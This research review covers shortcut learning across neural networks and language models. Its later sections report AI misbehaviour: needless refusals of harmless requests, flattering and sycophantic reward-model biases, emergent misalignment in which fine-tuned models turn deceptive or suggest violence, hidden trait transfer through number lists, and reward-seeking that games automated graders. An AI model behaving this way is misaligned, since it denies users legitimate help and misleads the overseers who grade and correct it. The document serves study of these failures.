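CKA scores, neighbor overlap and matched dictionary features can show that two models have similar representations, but they can't show whether a shared feature is spurious. A good vision model should encode both grass and cow shape, so finding a shortcut requires testing whether the model relies on grass to recognize cows.

One such test already exists for single models. Researchers delete a few dictionary features linked to a known spurious cue, then check whether the model's classifications stop following the cue and keep following the intended property. Ghosh and colleagues ran this test on their autoencoders to compare dictionaries. To study convergence, researchers would need to run it on the same feature in many models.

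Researchers could start with images like those in Waterbirds, where the background and the bird can vary independently, and train networks that differ in seed, architecture and data source. A dictionary like the one Ognev and colleagues built would identify the features that all the networks encode. Training several dictionaries with different seeds for each network would show how many mismatches come from the autoencoder. The researchers would then delete one shared feature at a time and record how the networks' answers change. As a control, they would delete random directions of similar strength.

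Whether accuracy rises or falls on each background would distinguish core features from spurious ones. If deleting a feature makes a network worse at recognising waterbirds over water but better at recognising them over land, the network was relying on the background. If it gets worse at both, the feature probably represents the bird. Replacing the backgrounds in the images would check this result, because deleting one feature inside a network can disturb others.

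Prediction depends on the correlation between networks in how much each deletion changes their answers. The closest existing figure is the 0.48 that Ognev and colleagues found for their output scores. At that correlation, one model's score accounts for about 23% of the variation in another's. The figure for shortcuts could be higher, since training favors cues that are easy to extract, or lower, if the models encode the same cues but weigh them differently. Researchers can delete features only in models whose weights they have. For closed commercial models, they would have to change the inputs and compare the answers.

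## When the same training data yields different shortcuts

Several experiments have found that networks trained on the same data often learn different shortcuts, even when only the random seed changes, so the easiest cue doesn't always win. The usual explanation is underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a whole training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data.

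They contrast underspecification, where two identically trained models can fail in different ways, with structural failure, where a model can't get the best possible score without the shortcut. One example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information from the doctors' examination that the picture itself may have lacked, so any classifier trained to score well would use them. Structural failures should therefore recur in every model.

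D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. The growth rate is 0.3 per day when β = 0.5 and D = 5, and also when β = 0.4 and D = 10. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the infected share of the population peaks at about 23% in the first and 40% in the second.

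### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known evidence comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned Google's 2018 language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's activations into an answer.

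On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts that work well on MNLI. The simplest, word overlap, is to answer "implied" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This rule fails on "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

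HANS has a category for each shortcut. The table shows accuracy on the pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| Shortcut: answer "implied" if the second sentence is... | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first, in any order | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| an unbroken run of words from the first | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
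| a complete grammatical unit of the first | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

The same 100 models differed widely on one shortcut and failed almost uniformly on another. An average near zero leaves less room for variation, but the contrast remains after accounting for that. The largest possible standard deviation is 45 points for an average of 28% and 22 points for an average of 5%. The actual standard deviation was 27% of the maximum in the first row and 9% in the second. Even in the first row, the models behaved almost identically when the first sentence was passive, as in "The pilot was thanked by the nurse". No model was right more than 4% of the time on these.

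The models' errors on ordinary MNLI pairs gave little sign of these differences. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Models with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right or both be wrong on 73% of pairs, so the error consistency here was at least 0.74. That is about as high as the scores for image classifiers trained on the same photographs. Models with high error consistency on an ordinary test can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on a particular shortcut.

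### Separate basins

One might expect the models that relied on word overlap to abandon it with more training. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence against this by studying the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They blended the weights of two trained models, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

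If the loss stays low for every blend, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If it rises, a barrier separates them. The team used McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, so their result isn't independent evidence of how much the runs vary. But they found that the models with the best word-overlap scores were well connected to each other, as were those with the worst, while barriers tended to separate the two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting the models by basin is essentially the same as sorting them by their score on the word-overlap pairs.

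The models that relied less on word overlap had not necessarily learned the intended task. They formed the larger cluster and tended to use the grammatical-unit shortcut, which requires some knowledge of sentence structure. Models in the smaller cluster, trained on the same data, treated sentences more like unordered sets of words and did better on the pairs that break the grammatical-unit rule.

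Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in BERT models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases and to judge whether sentences were grammatical. On the paraphrase task, some runs near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted into the larger one late in training, but runs near the smaller cluster's centre became more firmly attached to it. A developer might therefore be able to predict a run's final shortcut from its early weights, but the prediction would not extend to a run with a new seed, which could end in the other cluster.

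### Changing the seed before fine-tuning

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were. For many professions, the researchers compared how similar the models rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They then correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

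The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models did almost equally well on the task. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun referred to, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed alone produced about as much variation as changing the type of model. Copies from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, especially on the pronoun task. All the correlations were positive, which suggests that every model learned the same stereotype and that the seed affected how closely each one followed it.

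Choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy would not have solved the problem. Accuracy correlated only weakly with the gender measure, at 0.21 on the similarity task and 0.08 on the pronoun task. Small differences in validation score may also be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task, the top 15% by validation score did only 0.09% better than average on the test set. A model that avoids one shortcut may also still rely on others. D'Amour and colleagues ran 12 further tests of their sentence-pair models, covering cues such as negation and spelling errors, and results on most pairs of tests were only weakly correlated.

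Image networks also varied with the seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures and 0.3 on brightened versions. This result shows that the networks had learned different rules, but pixelation changes many features at once, so it doesn't identify the shortcuts.

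The team also analysed a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. A small shift in the inputs, designed to harm one such network, tripled its error but barely affected another with the same test score. However, a first layer that never learns can't converge on common features, so real networks may share more weaknesses than these do.

### Differences between architectures

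Changing a network's architecture can affect both whether it learns a shortcut and how strongly it relies on it. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a handful of training pictures from one category, trained a network, and then added the same pattern to test pictures. Their score is the share of test pictures for which the pattern noticeably raised the predicted probability of that category.

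One to three examples with strong random noise over the whole picture, among at least 50,000, raised the score substantially. This held for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, averaged over five seeds. Architectures differed more when the cue was a small mark in one corner. Fully connected networks learned it from fewer than 100 examples, a convolutional network needed somewhat more, and ResNets and VGG16 hardly learned it. The number of weights didn't explain this ranking, since the convolutional network had more weights than the smallest fully connected one but needed more examples.

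The team tested ResNets and VGG16 only on CIFAR-10 and the other networks only on digits and clothing, which weakens the comparison. Their standard CIFAR-10 training also shifted and mirrored the pictures at random, which could move a corner mark or cut it off. Yang and colleagues suggested that networks sensitive to a few pixels are more likely to learn small patterns. Their own test is evidence against this, since fully connected networks were the least affected by deleting pixels. The size of the pattern, measured as the average change in pixel values, was a better predictor of the score. Across seven patterns, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the dataset.

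Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared architectures on the same data. They added a 4×4-pixel white square to every training image, at a position that revealed the image's category. Removing the squares reduced accuracy most for vision transformers, less for fully connected networks, and least for convolutional networks. Position is probably harder for convolutional networks to use as a cue, as it would have been with the stars and moons.

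Convolutional networks aren't always the more resistant design, however, as Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, show. They fine-tuned five networks on Waterbirds and on pictures of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appeared beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring group of test pictures, averaged over five runs:

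| Network | Type | Waterbirds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 46% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 63% | 22% |
| ResNeXt | Convolutional | 70% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 65% | 16% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 66% | 12% |

The standard deviation between runs was only one or two percentage points, so changing the seed mattered far less here than changing the architecture. Both transformers did better than ResNet-18 on Waterbirds but much worse on skin lesions, so no single ranking of the architectures by resistance to shortcuts would hold for both cues.

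Networks that rely on the same cue may also store it differently. Le and colleagues found some units in convolutional networks that responded only to the spurious feature, but had trouble isolating such units in transformers. Tsoy and Konstantinov compared four architectures and found that no single block of layers accounted for the whole effect of a shortcut. In fine-tuned networks, dataset and architecture explained 87% of the variation in where the network encoded the spurious feature. A method that removes a shortcut from one network by editing a particular layer may therefore fail on another network with the same shortcut.

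### Learning rates and counterexamples

Developers also choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in gradient descent. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) that large learning rates made networks rely less on shortcuts. The result held across synthetic and natural image sets and for architectures from small fully connected networks to a vision transformer. The team raised the rate only until training failed or accuracy dropped sharply.

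Their explanation depends on counterexamples, the training pictures for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Large steps quickly make a network confident. While it still relies on the shortcut, it is also confident in its wrong answers on the counterexamples, and the standard loss penalises confident errors heavily. If the network's score for the category the shortcut suggests exceeds its score for the other by *m*, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) for an ordinary picture and log(1 + e^m) for a counterexample. If 2.5% of the pictures are counterexamples, they contribute about 10% of the total loss when *m* = 1 and about 95% when *m* = 5, so further training then mostly corrects the errors the shortcut causes.

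In the experiments, the networks in which counterexamples reached the largest share of the loss also relied least on the shortcut. This is a correlation, and Barsbey and colleagues say their account of the mechanism is incomplete.

Suhail and Sethi report the opposite, that large learning rates increased reliance on the white squares. The two results may be compatible. In Suhail and Sethi's data the square always revealed the right category, so there were no counterexamples to produce confident errors. Barsbey and colleagues' artificial datasets contained between 2.5% and 10% counterexamples. If this explanation is right, two developers with the same data and architecture could get different shortcuts by choosing different learning rates, and which rate led to more reliance on the cue would depend on whether the data contained exceptions to it.

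### Signals that only a matching model can learn

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of dependence on the starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When both models were copies of GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

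The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, but according to the paper these two share a starting point. The team also tested a small digit classifier, where they could change the starting weights without changing anything else. The student learned from the teacher only if both had the same starting weights.

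A short calculation shows why matching weights matter. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights and that training has moved the teacher by a small amount Δ_T. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student by

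Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, so Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on, and it generally moves closer. This can change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to those inputs. The guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

A love of owls isn't a shortcut, because it doesn't help the student predict a correct label. But the experiment shows that one model can easily learn a pattern that another barely detects in the same data. A cue's availability can therefore depend on a network's initial weights as well as on the data.

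### When runs should agree

Runs may learn the same shortcut when one cue is much more available than its rivals, and learn different rules when several are about equally easy to learn. This would reconcile these results with the evidence for convergence, but it is an inference from the studies taken together, and none of them tested it directly.

A simple model makes the idea more precise. Suppose that two cues predict the label equally well, that cue A is easier to learn by an amount *g*, and that the random seed adds noise with a standard deviation of σ. If each run adopts whichever cue comes out ahead, the probability that it adopts A is

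p = Φ(g/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs adopt the same cue with probability p² + (1 − p)²:

| Gap divided by noise (g/σ) | Runs that adopt cue A | Pairs of runs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A moderate gap is enough for near-universal agreement, while runs with no gap agree only half the time.

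Several findings fit the idea that runs are more likely to learn different shortcuts when no cue is much easier to learn than the others. Backgrounds fill most of a Waterbirds picture, and Le and colleagues' runs hardly differed in their reliance on them. Yang and colleagues found that strong noise over a whole picture affected every type of network they tested, but a small corner mark did not affect every type. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that almost every run learns the same shortcut for a cue that is much easier than the core feature and almost always right. Juneja and colleagues' two clusters are what we would expect if two rules for comparing sentences were about equally easy to reach from BERT's pretrained weights.

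The BERT results are weaker support than they seem, because nobody measured how easy each rule was to learn before fine-tuning. It would be circular to conclude that the word-overlap rule was about as easy as its rivals because results varied between runs. It is also hard to attribute the models' uniform failures on passive sentences to the ease of word overlap, since the same rule gives the wrong answer when the subject and object are swapped, and some models did fairly well on those sentences. Perhaps those models had learned to use the order of the nouns, which is also a shortcut and fails on passives.

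Other results don't fit the simple version above. D'Amour and colleagues' models followed gender stereotypes to varying degrees, but the simple version assumes that each run picks one cue. The learning-rate experiments changed how much networks relied on a cue without changing the cue or its rivals, so the gap must depend partly on the training procedure. Experiments on pretraining seeds and subliminal learning show that it also depends on the starting weights. A gap measured in one model may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in a model with different pretraining.

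Researchers could test the idea by adapting Hermann and colleagues' artificial data. They would build datasets in which two cues predict the label equally well, varying how strongly each cue appears in the input. They would first measure each cue's availability separately, for example by counting the training steps a network needs to learn it when the other cue is uninformative. They would then train 50 networks with different seeds at each setting and test them on examples where the cues predict different labels.

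If the inference is right, the networks will differ most when the cues are equally available and become more alike as the gap widens in either direction. Researchers should record how far each network follows each cue, because at a gap of zero every network might use both equally. Such agreement would count against the simple model, as would wide variation at a large gap. Repeating the experiment with different learning rates, with and without counterexamples, and with several sets of pretrained weights would show whether one measurement of the gap can predict agreement across training recipes.

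## Shortcuts that language models pick up in post-training

Language models have many chances to learn shortcuts in post-training, because developers assemble the data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as coding, refusing dangerous requests, or correcting users' mistakes. Each collection also has accidental features, such as a recurring phrase or layout. If most prompts in very formal English come from the coding collection, a model can learn to respond to formal English with code.

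*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names the problem after these chunks of data. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. Correcting people and solving riddles are useful behaviours, but the models applied them where they didn't belong. Unlike the cow detector's labels, which settle what counts as a cow, post-training data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop.

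The researchers also reworded a similar sum and asked Haiku each version 20 times. It always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The arithmetic is the same in all four, so Haiku must be relying on some cue in the wording, but the researchers found no clear rule for which wordings make it answer no.

### A search for misplaced behaviour

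To find such failures in bulk, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF. It needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial products. The user supplies a description of the failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a long list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". The search then repeats four steps:

1. It combines up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that fits each combination. A round usually has 360 prompts.
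2. The model under test answers them, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 indicate a clear failure.
3. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.
4. It draws attributes for the next round in proportion to those weights.

If one attribute appears in kept prompts that scored 90 and 80, and another only in a prompt that scored 40, the search is about four times as likely to draw the first. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel until the scores levelled off, usually after 5 to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of 75 final outputs that were failures:

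| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's distress | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
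| Needless maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

The commercial models date from late 2025 and have newer successors. Every model tested produced some cold analysis, wrong contradictions and needless refusals, so these failures recur across developers. Their rates differ sharply, even between models from the same developer. For five of the seven models, nearly all the refusal outputs were failures, compared with only 1% for Opus 4.5, which shares a developer with two of those five. No model was best throughout, since Opus 4.5 produced needless code more often than any other commercial model.

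The search keeps only the worst answers it finds, so these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. It consists of 15 parallel searches, each with ten rounds of 360 prompts, for a total of 54,000 prompts. A model that failed on one in 500 of them would produce 108 failures, enough to fill all 75 places even if the search never learned which attributes worked. The low figures are more informative, because they show that a search of this size found almost no harmless request that Opus 4.5 would refuse.

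The failures the searches found were mostly repeatable. Murray and colleagues reworded 45 top prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models, which describe the intended behaviour in detail, lowered the rates greatly.

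The table also can't show that the models share cues. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with some routine code, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers, while GPT-5.1 refused an educational question about the Holocaust. Both count as needless refusals, but the triggers have nothing obvious in common. The list of attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts, so the search may have been better at finding that model's triggers than the others'.

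### Tracing a failure to its training data

Tülu 3 is an open assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 released all of its training data, so Murray and colleagues could search the data for the causes of the model's failures. Their tracing tool, TURF, uses a language model to write ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every response, then groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. Given a failure, TURF identifies what is wrong with the response, finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data, and counts how often each prompt cluster occurs with them. The attribute of the failing prompt with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

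Tülu tends to answer formal requests with code, and the tool linked this habit to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding collection.

Another trigger was LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. In one maths collection, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other maths collections, and 65% of the responses use a Python algebra tool called SymPy. Tülu has no access to SymPy, but it tried to use it 50% more often when the researchers added LaTeX to maths problems without changing their content. Its accuracy fell because it often made up incorrect SymPy output.

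One of these tests also included Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu's data-extraction exercises, which ask for very short answers. Tülu's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B barely changed. The layout was therefore a shortcut for Tülu but not for Qwen2-7B, presumably because only Tülu had trained on those exercises.

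Murray and colleagues retrained models on altered data to establish cause. Tülu's training set includes about 250 examples that correct a false premise, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples that accept true claims in the same format. Removing the whole collection of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back also lowered the background rate of denials, so a shortcut can come from more than one set of examples.

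Tülu often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with a harmless remark that it hopes the answer is correct. In the training data, 93% of responses to such problems contain this phrase. Models retrained without the phrase in their fine-tuning data never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining.

Later training and larger model size didn't reliably remove these shortcuts. Reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu were fine-tuned on the same data, and all three learned the measured correlations.

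### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

A shortcut can also involve grammar rather than particular words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If questions about geography usually follow one template, a model can learn to answer any question that follows it with a country. In the paper's example, a model that correctly places Paris in France also answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

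Researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own template. Accuracy was 92–94% on familiar pairings of template and fact, but fell to 40–51% when the researchers put the same facts into another type's template. Accuracy stayed at 90–93% when they replaced key words with their opposites but kept the matching template. The largest model handled paraphrases better than the smallest but lost just as much accuracy when the template changed.

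This experiment shows that models can learn the shortcut from data designed to contain it. The team also tested three existing models, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o, on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions, and found signs of the shortcut in all three. The effect varied between models and tasks. On a sentiment task with synonyms substituted, switching to another subject's template lowered OLMo's accuracy from 85% to 48% but left Llama's at 33%. With opposites substituted, Llama's fell from 67% to 22%. The test works best when researchers know which data a model trained on. OpenAI hasn't published that for GPT-4o, so the model may have learned the templates from FlanV2 itself or from similar text elsewhere.

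### Biases in reward models

Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. If people usually choose the longer answer because it is more complete, the reward model can learn the shortcut of scoring length instead of completeness. Longer answers then do earn the assistant more reward, so it may become wordy without having learned a shortcut of its own.

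Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for five such cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one cue while changing as little else as possible, and people and models then chose between the two versions. Across the five cues, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Four reward models built on different sizes of Gemma and Llama disagreed with people most often about jargon and vagueness, in more than half of cases.

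All four reward models had trained on the same public collection of preferences, Skywork, so their agreement is weak evidence of independent convergence. In a sample of the collection, when only one of two answers used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon was thus only a weak predictor of people's choices, yet the reward models came to favour it much more than people did. Jargon may be easy for a network to detect, which would fit the earlier finding that networks can favour an available cue over a more predictive one, but the study didn't measure availability.

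Bharadwaj and colleagues also used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Models from three companies therefore share the bias, and simply imitating these people's preferences would not produce it.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) compared five reward models from three sources and found that some biases recur with the same sign and others don't. All five scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. All five also tended to favour agreement with the user, even on questions they otherwise got right. When the user suggested a wrong answer, they scored it higher in 24% to 63% of cases. But an older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised them.

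In a rough comparison, the training pipeline seems to affect how often models agree with wrong suggestions at least as much as the base model does. Two of the models were built by different developers on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and they agreed 31% and 58% of the time. Three came from the same developer's training pipeline but had different base models, and they agreed 24%, 31% and 43% of the time, although one of the three was far smaller than the others.

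The fifth bias Fein and colleagues measured was for or against the style of particular language models. For each answer, they calculated how probable the text was under a given language model compared with the median of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. They suggest that reward models learn this bias from preference data that language models helped to write. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are all common sources of text in public preference datasets.

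### Why emergent misalignment resembles a shortcut

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first demonstration, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including one that suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

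Emergent misalignment resembles a shortcut because the training data underspecify the rule to be learned. Suppose that every training example gives harmful medical advice. At least two rules fit, since the model could give harmful answers to medical questions only or to any question. The data don't rule out the broad rule because they contain no good answers on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026) as arguing that models learn the broad rule more easily than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to reach a narrower rule by varying the learning schedule. Among runs that fitted the training data equally well, none behaved clearly better on other subjects.

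The cow detector is only partly analogous to the misaligned model, because the detector relies on an irrelevant cue, the grass, while the model ignores the subject of the question, which should affect its answer. A preference for simple rules could produce both errors, but researchers can't test for the model's error by removing a cue from the prompt.

Models differ greatly in how strongly they show the effect. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with the same procedure and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If a behaviour's rate was *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, its shift was

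shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Two older Qwen models scored 0.236 and 0.197, so a model's family alone doesn't determine its shift.

Deception was the most widely shared change, with shifts between 0.33 and 0.64 in seven models and almost none in Qwen3.8. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at rates of 46–70%, which makes the shifts look larger than the changes in behaviour. For example, a shift of 0.425 from a starting rate of 60% means an increase to 77%. Qwen3.8 may have changed so little partly because its fine-tuning added weights to the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. The team used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

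Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour could still misbehave in different ways, much as McCoy and colleagues' BERT models had the same test scores but different shortcuts. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on a standard eight-question test. In the typical pair, the largest difference between the models' shifts on any one behaviour was 0.28. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

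Emergent misalignment can also depend on surface features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, most of the effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Similar directions and a possible shared circuit

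If different bad datasets lead models to the same broad rule, the models might also encode it in the same way. To check, researchers compute a direction in activation space by averaging a model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned ones. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets were highly similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and concluded that misaligned models converge on a common representation.

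Li and colleagues found that this holds only for datasets with similar formats. The first three rows of the table compare fine-tunes of one Olmo model, and the last three compare fine-tunes of one Qwen model:

| Training data of the two fine-tunes | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
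| Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The fifth row is the most informative because only the format of the advice changed. Interventions gave similar results. The Olmo model with bad medical training gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Deleting its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but deleting the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. At least some of the convergence that Soligo and colleagues found must therefore reflect the question-and-answer format that their datasets shared.

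Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also use the same parts of the network. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Attention heads carry information from one word to another in a transformer. Haseeb and Tahir copied one head's output at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations in the misaligned direction.

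Three heads were in the top five for all three models. With 368 heads to choose from, three random sets of five would have almost no chance of sharing even one. The heads also affected behaviour. The researchers put the original model's outputs back into each fine-tuned model's top five heads and counted misaligned answers to nine test prompts, with 16 answers per prompt:

| Fine-tune | Unchanged | Top five heads restored | Five random heads restored |
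|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Transplanting their outputs from one fine-tune to another recovered 59% to 119% of their effect on the model's preference for fixed misaligned answers. This is evidence that the fine-tunes rely on the same features as well as encoding them.

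However, the three models are hardly independent. They started from the same weights, used the same optimizer seed and nearly the same training settings, and learned from three advice datasets of the kind that Li and colleagues found to give similar directions. Some heads in the original model may already have strongly influenced the tone of its answers. If so, almost any fine-tuning that changed the tone would work through them. Random choice is therefore too easy a baseline, and a better one would be the top heads of models fine-tuned to be, say, cheerful or terse. Haseeb and Tahir say that their result doesn't establish that the heads would recur in other architectures or with other seeds. Their experiment shows how one base model tends to change, which is useful to anyone who fine-tunes that model, but it provides little evidence about models from other developers.

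### Reward-seeking as a candidate shortcut

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the model's answers. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second strategy reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards only the intended behaviour, the two strategies produce the same answers, just as recognising cows by their shape or by the grass around them does when every cow stands on a pasture.

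A developer can correct the cow detector by adding pictures of cows on beaches, but no such counterexample exists for reward-seeking, because the grader supplies the labels. If the grader makes a mistake, training rewards the model that follows the grader. By the narrower definition of misgeneralization, such mistakes are faulty rewards rather than shortcuts. "Shortcut" fits the cases where the grader and developer agreed throughout training and disagree only later.

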